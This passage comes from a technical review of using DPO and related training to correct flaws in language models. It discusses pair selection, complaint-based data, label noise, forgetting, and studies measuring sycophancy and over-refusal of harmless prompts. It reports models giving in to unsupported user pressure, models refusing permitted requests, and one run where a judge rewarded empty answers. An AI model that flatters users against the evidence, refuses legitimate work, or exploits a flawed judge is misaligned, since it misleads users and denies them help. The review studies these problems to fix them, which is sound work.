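The harmlessness results for Gemma-2B are the main exception. Random choice led to a severe loss of general ability in some runs, and selection prevented it. Selection also had the higher win rate, although the researchers write that its stabilizing effect never produced meaningful gains in win rate. But selection doesn't look like a reliable safeguard. On general instructions, Gemma lost about as much accuracy with selection as with random choice when Skywork was the judge, and Llama lost accuracy only with selection when DeBERTa was the judge. Each setting also had only a few runs, so one collapse could decide the average.

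A developer could catch such a collapse by reading a few answers. In one Gemma run with the Beaver judge, the average answer shrank from 206 characters to zero. By step 500, all 16 sampled answers were empty, but the judge still gave the model a win rate above 70%.

Selection also made each cycle take 20.2 times as long, or 181 seconds instead of 9. For 10,000 pairs, that adds about 7.5 hours of processor time, or $30 at the price assumed earlier. A human label that takes 45 seconds costs 25 cents, so selection would recover that $30 by saving 120 of the 10,000 labels. If a language model did the labeling, selection would have to save about 7,500. The extra time is therefore a strong objection only when labels are cheap. The more serious problem is that selection saved no labels in most of these tests.

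They tested only the rule that favors large differences in implicit reward, so Yang and colleagues' small-difference rule and *ActiveDPO* may do better. All of these studies also concern general quality, where a model can learn something from almost any pair of answers.

### Whether a rare flaw is different

Careful selection can help much more when useful pairs are rare. Among the recipe assistant's 10,000 pairs, a perfect rule would find the 100 mixed pairs on allergies with 100 labels, while random choice would need all 10,000. But a model may be unsure about a pair for many reasons, such as an unusual dish or a difference in tone, and the rules described so far don't target the flaw. *ActiveDPO* might pick allergy questions because they are unlike most others, but it would pick other unusual questions too.

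A rough automatic check could work better. Suppose it flags 80% of the mixed pairs and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It would flag 278 pairs, 80 of them mixed, so people would label about 3.5 pairs to find each mixed one, instead of 100. Even a search for the word "allergy" would remove most irrelevant pairs. It would miss users who write that nuts make their throat swell, so the developer should still label a small random sample.

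The closest experiment on repair is Li and Wang's *An Empirical Study of Sample Selection Strategies for Large Language Model Repair* (2025). They compared training four older models on all of an existing dataset with training them on half of it, to make the models less toxic. They chose the half at random or by one of five rules, which favored varied examples, difficult ones, or ones far from the center of a cluster. The table shows toxicity scores after DPO, in percent, on 50 prompts that tend to provoke toxic text.

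| Model | Before | All pairs | Random half | Selected half, best to worst rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large (0.8B) | 41.9 | 30.6 | 37.9 | 34.4–38.5 |
| GPT-Neo (1.3B) | 39.7 | 23.5 | 33.8 | 31.1–32.8 |
| GPT-2 XL (1.6B) | 44.8 | 27.0 | 36.4 | 36.3–41.3 |
| Pythia (2.8B) | 39.0 | 12.2 | 19.0 | 19.5–19.8 |

The rule for choosing pairs made little difference, and random choice did nearly as well as the best rule in most cases. Using half the pairs was clearly worse than using all of them. For GPT-2 XL, a random half achieved about 47% of the toxicity reduction from using all of them. But training on half the pairs also took about half as long, so fewer updates may explain part of the gap.

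The rules mattered more for supervised fine-tuning than for DPO. Toxicity in GPT-2 XL ranged from 10.8% to 27.7% depending on how Li and Wang chose the half, although results also varied a lot between runs. They recommend their own clustering rule as the best overall, but their DPO results give little reason to prefer it.

This is evidence that careful selection doesn't help once a developer has good repair pairs. It doesn't show whether selection can find such pairs in ordinary traffic, because every pair in the dataset already contrasted toxic text with acceptable text.

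### User complaints as a source of pairs

Users point out some flaws without being paid. *DRIFT* draws on a dataset of 88,920 real conversations. GPT-4 judged the user to be dissatisfied in 12% of them and satisfied in only 5%. Signs of dissatisfaction include corrections and repeated requests, so the method doesn't rely on feedback buttons, which few users press. It uses the reply that disappointed the user as the rejected answer. The chosen answer is a new reply that the current model writes after reading the whole conversation, including the complaint.

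The researchers first trained Qwen2.5 models on 491 pairs from conversations in which a revised answer had satisfied the user. They then ran two rounds of *DRIFT* on about 11,000 complaints. WildBench is a benchmark of difficult requests from real users. The AlpacaEval 2 win rates are corrected for length.

| Test and model | Before | After 491 pairs | After *DRIFT* |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildBench, 7B | 48.7 | 49.1 | 51.7 |
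| WildBench, 14B | 55.1 | 54.9 | 58.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2, 7B | 39.7 | 42.1 | 42.7 |
| AlpacaEval 2, 14B | 43.6 | 45.8 | 44.9 |

*DRIFT* clearly improved WildBench scores, whereas the study's version of iterative DPO lowered them for both models. On AlpacaEval 2, most of the improvement came from the first 491 pairs.

Complaints come from people who ran into a flaw, so they are a promising way to find prompts that trigger it, but only if users notice the flaw. A customer will object to a four-paragraph answer about opening hours but may never discover that a source was invented. Users also complain about appropriate answers, such as a refusal to help with something dangerous, and *DRIFT* would treat that refusal as the rejected response. The researchers found no increase in toxic output or successful attacks after training, but a developer correcting a safety flaw should filter out such complaints.

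*DRIFT* also does not check that the new answer is better. If the recipe assistant suggests nuts again after a complaint, both answers in the pair show the flaw. A judge that only checks the new answers for nuts would cost little to run, and removing the pairs it flags would leave only mixed pairs, in which one answer shows the flaw and the other does not.

### When the labels are unreliable

More labels don't help much if too many of them are wrong. Ye and colleagues studied this by having small language models supervise larger ones on mathematics, database queries and safe instruction following. The small models wrote the examples for supervised fine-tuning and labeled the preference pairs for DPO. Applying DPO after supervised fine-tuning improved the larger models little or not at all, and sometimes made them worse. On the mathematics task, DPO did help when the labels were perfectly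 accurate.

They trace the failure to the KL penalty. When the labels were unreliable, a weak penalty let the model learn the judge's mistakes, but a strong one prevented the large changes needed to undo errors from earlier fine-tuning. This is a serious problem for common flaws. With $\beta = 1$ instead of 0.1, a reward lead of 2 shifts the balance between two answers by only 2 nats, which would barely affect a bad answer with a 30-nat lead.

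Their alternative, iterative label refinement, uses comparisons to improve the fine-tuning examples instead:

1. Split the fine-tuning examples into two halves and train a separate model on each.
2. Have each model write new answers to the prompts in the half it didn't train on.
3. Ask the judge to compare each new answer with the existing one.
4. Replace the existing answer if the judge prefers the new one, changing at most 15% of the examples per round.
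5. Retrain the original base model on the updated examples, and repeat.

A wrong label does limited damage here, because it changes one example and the next model starts afresh. The method beat DPO in all four settings that used small models as supervisors. It also beat DPO in a test with hurried human workers, who made 1,000 comparisons per method in each of two rounds. DPO still improved the model in that test, and the researchers think the workers' comparisons were fairly reliable.

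For a DPO-trained model, refinement makes sense if the flaw comes from the fine-tuning examples. If the shop assistant rambles because its human-written examples ramble, replacing them removes the cause, but the examples may already be fine if it learned to ramble from preference labels. Refinement also requires the original fine-tuning data and a full retraining from the base model, so the developer would have to repeat the earlier DPO training to keep any useful effects it had.

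The developer can also buy more labels for each pair. If each label is right 72% of the time and errors are independent, a majority vote among three is right about 81% of the time, for three times the cost. If all three judges favor long answers, voting won't correct that bias, and the developer would do better to change their instructions.

### Testing selection on a rare flaw

Researchers could test whether selection helps with repair by starting with a DPO-trained model whose flaw a program can detect. They would build three pools of 100,000 unlabeled pairs each, with mixed pairs making up 0.1%, 1% and 10% of the pools. They would then label 100, 1,000 or 10,000 pairs chosen at random, by large or small differences in implicit reward, by *ActiveDPO*, or by a rough check for the flaw. Every run should have the same number of training updates, to avoid the problem in Li and Wang's comparison.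 Each setup should be run with at least five random seeds, because a single collapsed run can distort an average of three.

Selection could help by finding more mixed pairs or by finding mixed pairs that reduce the flaw more effectively. To distinguish these effects, the developer should train some models on mixed pairs picked by the rule and others on the same number picked at random from all the mixed pairs in the pool. If both sets reduce the flaw equally, the rule helps only by finding mixed pairs, and the developer should use whichever method finds them at the lowest cost, which might well be a keyword search.

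## Whether a correction spreads to related behavior

A correction can spread too far even when the preference pairs are well chosen. Each pair shows which of two answers is better for one prompt, but not which other prompts the same preference applies to. A recipe assistant trained only on questions from people with nut allergies learns to prefer recipes without nuts. It may then stop suggesting almonds to people who can eat them, because no training pair has a recipe with nuts as the better answer.

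### How a lesson reaches other prompts

In a simplified model, a correction spreads to other prompts in proportion to how similar their representations are to those of the training prompts. Suppose the assistant represents each prompt as a unit vector $h$ and prefers a nut-free recipe over one with nuts by $\langle w, h \rangle$ nats. Training on allergy questions, represented by $h_a$, moves the weights $w$ in the direction of $h_a$. A step that changes the preference by 10 nats on allergy questions also changes it by $10\,\langle h_a, h_o \rangle$ nats on ordinary baking questions, represented by $h_o$. If the similarity $\langle h_a, h_o \rangle$ is 0.6, the preference on ordinary questions shifts by 6 nats.

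Opposite pairs can counteract this. Suppose the developer adds an equal number of ordinary questions for which the recipe with almonds is the better answer. The same step now changes the two preferences by

$$\text{allergy: } 10 - 6 = +4 \text{ nats}, \qquad \text{ordinary: } 6 - 10 = -4 \text{ nats}$$

The model's behavior on both kinds of question moves in the right direction, but a 10-nat correction takes 2.5 times as much training, or 20 times as much at a similarity of 0.95. If the model represents the two kinds of question identically, the pairs cancel out and it learns nothing.

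### Resisting pressure without ignoring evidence

Sycophancy is agreeing with a user against the evidence. A sycophantic model may drop a correct answer when the user says it is wrong but gives no reason. A developer can write preference pairs that favor keeping the answer, but the model may then also keep a wrong answer when the user has proof against it.

*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy and rational updating separately in Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B, Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-8B. The models answered questions about common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), obscure facts (PopQA), true-or-false claims (EX-FEVER) and algebra (AQuA). A second message then either suggested a wrong answer and asked if the model was sure, or gave a note supporting the correct answer.

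The yielding rate is the share of correct answers that the model abandoned under pressure, and the updating rate is the share of wrong answers that it corrected after reading the note. Before training, the average yielding rate ranged from 17% for Qwen3 to 74% for Llama-3.2, and the average updating rate ranged from 54% to 64%. The updating rate was lower, at 40% to 56%, when the same note appeared as the user's own opinion.

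For each model, the researchers built one set of pairs to train it to resist pressure, another to train it to update on evidence, and a third that combined the two. The pairs came from the model's own behavior before training, and the published rates suggest that they came from conversations it had already handled well. For example, the rates imply that Llama-3.1 kept a correct answer under pressure about 336 times, and its resistance set has exactly 336 pairs.

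The table shows how DPO on each set changed Llama-3.1's behavior. Each cell gives the percentage-point change in yielding (lower is better), followed by the change in updating (higher is better).

| Questions | Resist pressure | Update on evidence | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | −26.6, +0.1 | +20.7, +7.8 | −20.8, +11.9 |
| PopQA | −41.9, +9.6 | −26.4, +11.5 | −46.9, +13.5 |
| EX-FEVER | −32.9, −53.7 | +4.2, −12.5 | −26.4, +0.9 |
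| AQuA | −25.9, −18.3 | +11.7, +15.0 | +11.1, +7.3 |

On EX-FEVER, training to resist pressure did more harm than good because it reduced updating on evidence more than it reduced yielding to pressure. On PopQA, the same training improved both behaviors. One possible reason is that EX-FEVER's true-or-false questions have only one other answer, so pressure and evidence both push the model toward it, while a note about an obscure fact in PopQA often contains a name that the model can copy.

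Training to resist pressure reduced yielding to pressure in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset, but in nine of those 12, updating on evidence got worse with at least one version of the note. Training to update on evidence improved updating in 13 combinations, but increased yielding in seven of those 13. Training on the combined set reduced yielding and improved updating with both versions of the note in nine of the 16 combinations.

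These counts treat small and large changes alike. One of the nine cases of damage is a 3-point fall for Llama-3.1 on TruthfulQA, about two answers on a 120-question test, and it counts as much as the 53.7-point fall on EX-FEVER. The combined set looks more successful for Llama-3.1 when changes are judged by size. However, it had 1,211 pairs instead of 336, so some of its advantage may come from additional training.

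The most worrying result was for Qwen3, which rarely yielded before training but yielded more on all four datasets, by 4.5 to 17.4 points, after DPO on the resistance pairs. As a control, Ma and colleagues applied supervised fine-tuning to the chosen answers alone, and this reduced Qwen3's yielding on three of the four datasets. The rejected answers therefore seem to have caused at least part of the increase. Likelihood displacement could explain this, since Qwen3 already kept its answer in most of these conversations, but the experiment doesn't test for it.

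Supervised fine-tuning didn't remove the conflict between the two behaviors. Training on the resistance pairs reduced yielding in 13 of the 16 combinations but damaged updating in nine of those 13. Training on the update set improved updating in 14 combinations and increased yielding in nine. The combined set again improved everything in nine. However, the side effects were sometimes much smaller than with DPO. Averaged over the four datasets, training Llama-3.1 on the resistance pairs with DPO cut yielding by 32 points and updating by 16, while supervised fine-tuning cut yielding by 17 points and updating by 2.

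Ma and colleagues suggest that the two behaviors share much of the same mechanism. They compared how pressure and evidence each changed the model's internal activity, and found an average cosine similarity between 0.40 and 0.84 for every model and dataset. This points to the same difficulty as the simplified model, although the similarity there is a different quantity. Some of the overlap may come from adding any second message at all, because they measured both changes against a conversation without one.

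### Refusing harmless requests

Safety corrections can cause over-refusal, where a model turns down harmless requests. Phi-3's unnecessary refusals may be an example, but López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, provide a clearer one. They wanted Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation while still answering factual questions about politics. Training on refusals alone raised the refusal rate for manipulative requests from 9.5% to 84.8%, but it also raised refusals of XSTest's safe prompts from 2% to 74%. The training had a useful effect beyond politics too, reducing unsafe answers on three general benchmarks from 26.3% to 0.1%.

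To mark the boundary between harmful and harmless requests, the researchers rewrote harmful prompts as harmless ones on the same subject. For example, a request for election propaganda might become a question about how votes are counted. Adding about 5,000 of these rewritten prompts to the training data cut refusals of new harmless rewrites from 32.9% to 4.2%. Refusals of their harmful counterparts also fell, from 91.9% to 87.7%. Across 1,539 test prompts of each type, the model refused 443 fewer harmless prompts and 64 fewer harmful ones.

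Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on the harm. A developer might accept it for political slogans but not for instructions to make a weapon. The method used supervised fine-tuning on refusals rather than DPO, with a KL penalty that kept answers to harmless prompts close to the original model's. The results are therefore good evidence about which prompts to collect, but weaker evidence about the effect of training on preference pairs.

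Pan, Tong and colleagues (2025) used DPO in *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs*. They searched for harmless prompts that the model represents in nearly the same way as harmful ones, since these lie close to the boundary between answering and refusing. They trained on 2,400 such prompts, with GPT-4o's answer as the chosen response and the model's own as the rejected one. The table shows the percentage of harmless prompts refused on their own benchmark, MORBench, and on difficult prompts from OR-Bench, an earlier benchmark.

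| Model and test | Before | After random harmless prompts | After boundary prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, MORBench | 32.6 | 32.3 | 31.8 |
| Llama 2, OR-Bench | 76.5 | 75.1 | 73.8 |
| Qwen2.5, MORBench | 25.4 | 24.7 | 23.9 |
| Qwen2.5, OR-Bench | 52.3 | 50.8 | 49.5 |

Boundary prompts worked better than random ones every time, but the largest reduction was only 2.8 points. The reductions may have been small because the model's own answer was always the rejected one, whether or not it was a refusal. If the training prompts triggered refusals about as often as those in MORBench, at least two thirds of the pairs contained no refusal and so did not directly target the flaw. The comparison also covers only harmless prompts, so any loss of safety is unknown. Larger reductions could come with a considerable loss, because the model was trained to answer every training prompt.

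In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) trained on harmful requests and similarly worded harmless ones in many languages. They replaced the harmful words in a request with a blank, translated the template, and filled the blank with something harmful or harmless. For example, "How do I break into ___?" could end with "my neighbor's house" or "the music business". They began with supervised fine-tuning on refusals, helpful answers and general data.

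The researchers then ran DPO on each model's own samples. For harmful prompts, the chosen answer was a refusal and the rejected answer was unsafe. For harmless prompts, the chosen answer was helpful and the rejected answer was a refusal. If a model hadn't refused a harmless prompt, the researchers used a system instruction to make it refuse, so that they always had both a helpful answer and a refusal to pair. The fine-tuned models rarely gave unsafe answers, so only 9% of the pairs for Apertus, a Swiss model, involved harmful prompts.

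The next table gives average rates over 60 languages, in percent, for the original model, after fine-tuning, and after DPO.

| Model | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 10.3, 3.0, 1.4 | 10.3, 13.4, 6.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.9, 1.7, 2.0 | 4.5, 14.1, 5.3 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 21.5, 4.3, 2.9 | 2.7, 28.4, 19.8 |

DPO reduced over-refusal in all three models, and only Llama became less safe, though only slightly. This is the best evidence that preference pairs can change which requests a model refuses without making it less safe, but the loss also included a small supervised term. After DPO, Olmo still refused seven times as many harmless requests as it had originally.

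The improvement on templates didn't always carry over to prompts written differently. During the DPO stage, Olmo's refusals on OR-Bench rose from 26.4% to 49.8%. Neuwinger and colleagues found that about 20% of OR-Bench prompts are harmful, so some of the added refusals may be appropriate. The labels on their own data are also uncertain. Human raters agreed with 91% of the harmful labels but only 65% of the harmless ones, often because a softened or fictional request still seemed harmful.

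### Sycophancy from neutral pairs

DPO can also change a model's behavior in ways that no preference pair seems to demonstrate. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) traces sycophancy in Olmo 3 to its DPO stage. The researchers used 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study answered correctly, then challenged each answer with a question such as "Are you sure?" Olmo 3 switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before DPO and 32% afterward.

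The preference data contain almost nothing about this situation. Only 4% of the examples have several turns, and the user corrects a fact in just 11. None of those 11 rewards false agreement. When exactly one answer in a pair accepted a user's false premise, that answer was chosen only 10.6% of the time.

The cause appears to be which models wrote the answers. In about half of the data, Qwen3-32B wrote every chosen answer and the smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote every rejected one. The larger model gave in when challenged 22.5 times as often as the smaller one. Olmo's rate reached 35% when Blank and colleagues trained it only on this half, and fell to 0.6% when they swapped the labels.

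This fits the earlier formula for the model that minimizes the DPO loss. If one model writes all the preferred responses and another writes all the rejected ones, DPO rewards whatever the first model does more often than the second. But the formula only covers answers to prompts in the data, so it doesn't explain how a habit spreads to other conversations. Presumably the larger model's ordinary answers show slight signs of the habit.

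In 15 further training runs with other pairs of models, the log ratio of the two models' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the trained model's rate. Larger models also tended to be more sycophantic, so the ratio partly reflects a difference in size. Six similar losses produced at least as much sycophancy as DPO, so the effect isn't specific to DPO. Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers increased sycophancy less than half as much.

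Blank and colleagues tried to reduce sycophancy by filtering out pairs whose internal representation pointed in the same direction as the change in the model. This method had removed 63% of another unwanted behavior in earlier work, but here discarding up to 60,000 of the roughly 260,000 pairs had little effect. The signal seems to be spread thinly over the whole dataset, since about 75,000 randomly chosen pairs from the two-model data were enough to match the original increase in sycophancy.

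Given that number, a few hundred targeted pairs, like the 280 that fixed Gemma's outbursts, probably contain too little of this signal to matter. The risk is larger with the general preference data that developers mix in to protect other behavior, and with large rounds where a stronger model writes every chosen answer and the flawed model writes every rejected one. Using a mix of models for both the chosen and the rejected answers reduces the risk. The part of Olmo's data that drew on 23 models produced less than half of the full increase. Before using the source models' answers, the developer can also measure how often those models give in to pressure.

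### Averages that hide damaged groups

A correction can improve the average while harming some of the people the model serves. Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026) give an example in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, though they apparently used supervised fine-tuning rather than DPO, since they trained on survey questions with answers from the groups they wanted to help. Their result is still a useful warning for DPO because the problem lies in how developers measure a correction.

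They asked models to answer the survey question "How important is God in your life?" as a person of a given country, sex, age and education. They compared the answers with those of real people in 63 such groups from China, Slovakia and the United States. The error for each group is the average distance the model's answers would have to move along the ten-point scale to match the real distribution, divided by the longest possible distance.

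The researchers then fine-tuned Bielik-11B, a Polish model, on other survey questions answered by the five groups it had represented worst. The measured bias fell by 16.8%, and all five groups improved. But the five worst-represented groups were now older Chinese people instead of older Americans. Chinese respondents rated the importance of God at 2.8 on average, compared with 6.7 for Americans, so a general shift toward religious answers would produce this pattern. A developer who checked only the average bias, or only the five target groups, would have missed this change.

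### Testing how far a correction spreads

A fair test has to check for changes in every kind of behavior related to the flaw. The table gives examples for an assistant trained to resist pressure.

| What to test | Example | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| The flaw | The user insists on a wrong answer without giving a reason | The assistant still gives in |
| Its opposite | The user quotes a reliable source that corrects the assistant | The assistant keeps its wrong answer |
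| Paraphrases | The user says "My teacher disagrees" instead of "Are you sure?" | The correction works only with the wording used in training |
| Other languages | The same conversations in Estonian or Swahili | The flaw remains, or the correction overshoots |
| Subgroups | The same conversations with users of different ages, countries or education | The average improves while one group does worse |

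Results from Neuwinger and colleagues show that testing only in English can miss problems in other languages. After fine-tuning and DPO, Olmo refused 10.1% of harmless template requests in English, compared with 10.3% originally, but its refusal rate for such requests rose from 0.4% to 43.6% in Estonian and from 0.3% to 45.1% in Swahili. The safety benefit spread more evenly across languages. In 16 languages absent from the template training data, the share of harmful requests that Olmo answered fell from 15.1% to 3.3%.

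The questions should stay the same before and after training. Ma and colleagues calculated the yielding rate only from questions that a model first answered correctly. Training can change which questions those are, so some of the change in the rate may come from a different mix of questions. Blank and colleagues avoided this by using only questions that all their models answered correctly. To measure updating, a developer could use questions that both the original and the corrected model first got wrong.

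For each part of the test, a developer needs about 800 separate conversations before training and another 800 after to distinguish a 5-point change from chance when the rate is near 50%. Testing five languages and six groups in every combination would take 24,000 conversations for each version of the model. A developer who can't run that many could test each language and each group separately, then look more closely wherever a rate has changed.

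As a control, the developer could train another copy of the model on an equal number of pairs unrelated to pressure. If this copy also updates less on evidence, the cause is probably DPO in general or the source of the answers, and rewriting the pairs about pressure won't fix it.

### Whether opposite examples solve the problem

Good evidence supports including opposite examples from the start. Llama-3.1's updating on EX-FEVER fell by 53.7 points without evidence pairs but rose slightly when they were added. Adding harmless counterparts removed most of the needless refusals near the political boundary. Wang and colleagues' reverse pairs likewise limited the side effects of training a model to follow instructions.

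But opposite examples did not work reliably. In seven of Ma and colleagues' 16 combinations, the combined set did not improve every measure, and Qwen3 still yielded to pressure more on three of its four datasets. One possible reason, based on the simplified model, is that the two sets of pairs partly cancel when a language model represents pressure and evidence in similar ways. If so, more pairs of the same kind may help only slowly. Examples that make the difference between pressure and evidence more obvious could help more, such as two conversations that are identical except that one contains a source.

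Opposite pairs also create new preferences. If a baking question has two equally good answers, one with almonds and one without, training on pairs that always prefer the almond answer teaches the assistant to recommend almonds. It is better in such cases to keep the original model's behavior, as López-Ávila and colleagues did with a KL penalty on harmless prompts. Opposite pairs make sense for sycophancy, because a model should change its answer when the evidence is good.

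A developer can write opposite pairs, which prefer the opposite behavior in cases where the correction shouldn't apply, only for side effects that somebody has thought of. Nobody building Olmo's general preference data would have had a reason to include conversations about unsupported pressure. Harmless templates in 44 languages, including Estonian and Swahili, also didn't prevent the jump in refusals in those two. Opposite pairs are worth including whenever it is clear where the rule shouldn't apply, but the developer should keep some kinds of opposite case out of training and use them for testing. If the assistant handles only the kinds it trained on, it has learned specific exceptions rather than where the rule stops applying.

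## Effects on unrelated abilities, and what remains of the flaw

After new training, the recipe assistant may handle allergies well but make more mistakes when it scales a recipe for twelve people, even though none of the preference pairs involved arithmetic. Such losses, known as forgetting, are hard to catch because nobody can test everything a language model can do. The training may also change too little, so that the assistant still has the flaw but shows it less often.

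### Predicting forgetting from KL divergence

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) looked for a way to predict forgetting without testing old abilities. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions or tool use, with either supervised fine-tuning or GRPO, then tested it on six unrelated benchmarks. When both methods reached the same score on the new task, the GRPO model had kept more of its old abilities.

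The best predictor was the KL divergence between the original model $\pi_0$ and the trained model, measured on prompts from the new task:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\text{KL}\big(\pi_0(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big]$$

This version averages over the original model's answers, whereas the penalty behind DPO averages over the trained model's.

Shenfeld and colleagues tested the idea most thoroughly on a small image network. The network learned to tell odd digits from even ones. Any even digit was a correct answer for an even image, so many different output distributions were equally correct. The researchers measured forgetting on pictures of clothing, which the network had learned to classify earlier. A curve based on KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. Changes in the weights explained only 34% to 58%, depending on the measure, so small weight changes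 do not prove that a model kept its abilities. For the language models, KL divergence explained 71% of the variation.

Supervised training on the correct labels closest to the network's original outputs caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. This suggests that forgetting depends more on what the model learns to output than on the training method.

### Why sampling from the model keeps changes small

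Suppose a model gives a flawed answer to a prompt with probability $p$. A developer discards the flawed answers and trains the model to produce the rest in their original proportions. Every good answer becomes $1/(1-p)$ times as likely, so the new distribution $q$ satisfies

$$\text{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi_0) = -\log(1-p)$$

Shenfeld and colleagues prove that no other flawless distribution is closer to the original by this measure. If half of the model's original answers are flawed, it has to move 0.69 nats, and if 99% are, 4.6 nats. A model that learns to always give one particular written answer, which originally had probability $e^{-50}$, moves 50 nats. It also has to learn that answer's wording, length and style, even if the answer is no better than the model's own good ones.

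The theorem uses KL divergence in the opposite direction from the forgetting law. This made little difference in the image network, where the reversed measure still explained 93% of the variation.

Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the science questions to find out which part of reinforcement learning protects old abilities. GRPO samples answers from the current model and trains on both the right and wrong ones. 1–0 Reinforce, a simpler method, also samples from the current model but trains only on the right answers. Supervised fine-tuning trains on right answers from an outside source. SimPO, an offline method related to DPO that doesn't use a reference model, trains on those same right answers paired with wrong answers from another model.

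SimPO caused about as much forgetting as supervised fine-tuning, while 1–0 Reinforce caused about as little as GRPO. The source of the answers therefore mattered more than whether training used wrong answers.

This favors relabeling the model's own answers over writing new ones, but the evidence is indirect. SimPO has no reference model to limit how far the model drifts during training, so DPO might forget less on the same pairs. The theorem doesn't cover iterative DPO either, because it assumes that training keeps good answers in their original proportions, which DPO doesn't do when likelihood displacement occurs.

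### How fresh the samples must be

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) compared supervised fine-tuning with GRPO on four Llama and Qwen models. The supervised runs used answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama, filtered to keep only the correct ones. The table shows the gain on the trained task followed by the average drop on other tasks, in percentage points. A negative drop is an improvement.

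| Trained task | Llama-3.1-8B, supervised | Llama-3.1-8B, GRPO | Qwen2.5-7B, supervised | Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 25.2, 27.8 | 18.4, 3.4 | 24.2, 5.6 | 17.0, 0.2 |
| General knowledge | 11.1, 38.5 | 14.6, −0.2 | 9.4, 14.6 | 8.4, 0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5, 36.4 | 60.4, −0.5 | 10.4, 29.2 | 29.2, −0.3 |

Supervised training on arithmetic puzzles also damaged Llama's ordinary conversation, lowering its win rate on AlpacaEval from 41.6% to zero. After GRPO on the same puzzles, the win rate was 42.0%.

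Supervised fine-tuning on the original model's own correct answers, all sampled before training began, still caused severe forgetting. When the researchers drew new samples at the start of each pass through the data, Qwen forgot little or nothing and scored about as well on the trained task as it did when trained on the larger model's answers. Each pass covered 12,000 or more prompts, so the samples didn't have to come from the very latest version of the model. This suggests using several rounds of sampling and training instead of many passes over one batch.

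Chen and colleagues found a weaker link between KL divergence and forgetting. The correlation across their runs was 0.52, so KL divergence accounted for about 27% of the variation in forgetting. A small Qwen model with a KL divergence of 3.0 lost 14.0 points on other tasks, while a small Llama model with a KL divergence of 70.6 lost nothing. These runs used different tasks, and answers to arithmetic puzzles may leave more room for harmless changes. A developer should therefore compare KL divergences only between runs on the same prompts, treat them only as a warning sign, and still test old abilities directly.

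In a simulation with simple bell curves, on-policy training also began to cause forgetting when Chen and colleagues moved the new target further from the model's starting point. Correcting a flaw that appears in nearly every answer could cause the same problem, because the model's behavior would have to change a lot.

### What later work adds about DPO

Neither study tested iterative DPO, and work from 2026 only partly fills this gap. *CapTrack* (2026) measured forgetting after training on legal material. In preliminary experiments, GRPO lowered models' scores by an average of about 4% relative to their original scores, a drop comparable to DPO's. *Thomson* (2026) describes a training project in which plain supervised fine-tuning quickly degraded general ability, even with general data mixed in, while DPO was much more robust. Both results suggest that DPO causes less forgetting than its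 resemblance to SimPO would imply.

Other evidence on the value of fresh samples is mixed. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) trained a model on its own samples, with a version of the same model that was given extra information acting as the teacher. This preserved earlier abilities better than supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's answers. *GFT* (2026) likewise found that supervised fine-tuning moved a small mathematics model furthest from its starting point and caused the most forgetting, while GRPO did much less damage.

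These comparisons changed the loss along with the source of the answers. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) compared distillation on the student's own samples with distillation on other answers, using the same loss and learning rate for both. The student's own samples gave no consistent advantage, and training on other answers caused slightly less forgetting in nearly every comparison. The learning rate mattered far more. With one of the losses, lowering it prevented most of the forgetting and only slightly reduced accuracy on the trained task.

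Distillation gives the student much more detailed feedback than preference labels do, so the result may not carry over to DPO, but it still weakens the claim that on-policy data alone prevents forgetting. None of these studies gave the same labels to offline and iterative DPO and compared what each model forgot. Online DPO did cause losses in Oh and colleagues' runs with Gemma-2B.

A developer can test several learning rates on a small set of preference pairs without waiting for better evidence, and doing so takes little compute. The lowest rate that corrects the flaw is a sensible choice. However, low rates can fail to teach the new behavior. In Chen and colleagues' supervised runs, a smaller rate reduced forgetting, but the model never scored as well on the trained task as it did with a larger rate, even after more passes through the data.

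### Mixing, replay and small adapters

The most common safeguard is to mix general data with the correction pairs, which partly discourages updates that harm other abilities. This protects only the abilities that the general data covers, and *Thomson* shows that even a broad mixture may not be enough in supervised fine-tuning. To choose a better mixture, a developer can first run a small correction, see which abilities get worse, and add data for those.

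Developers can also replay pairs from earlier preference training, as DICE does. The effect of replay depends on the reference model. Suppose earlier training raised the log-probability of an old pair's preferred response by 20 nats relative to the rejected one. If the developer keeps the original reference and $\beta = 0.1$, the pair starts the new round with a gradient weight of 0.12. If the correction erases that gain, the weight rises to 0.5, so replay has a stronger effect as the model loses the old preference. If the developer resets the reference to the current model, the weight starts at 0.5, and replay strengthens the old preference even if the model hasn't lost any of it.

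Replaying old preference pairs can also bring back the flaw. If the shop assistant learned to ramble from the old labels, training on them again will make it ramble again. Before replaying them, the developer should relabel the old pairs or remove those that reward the flaw.

A third safeguard is a small adapter such as LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. Training only these matrices can still do a lot of damage. In *RESCUE*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to fine-tune two 8-billion-parameter models on corrected answers to mathematics problems the models had got wrong. Qwen3-8B improved from 80% to 88% on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 73% to 50% on the same test, and its average on eight other benchmarks fell from 62.4% to 56.6%.

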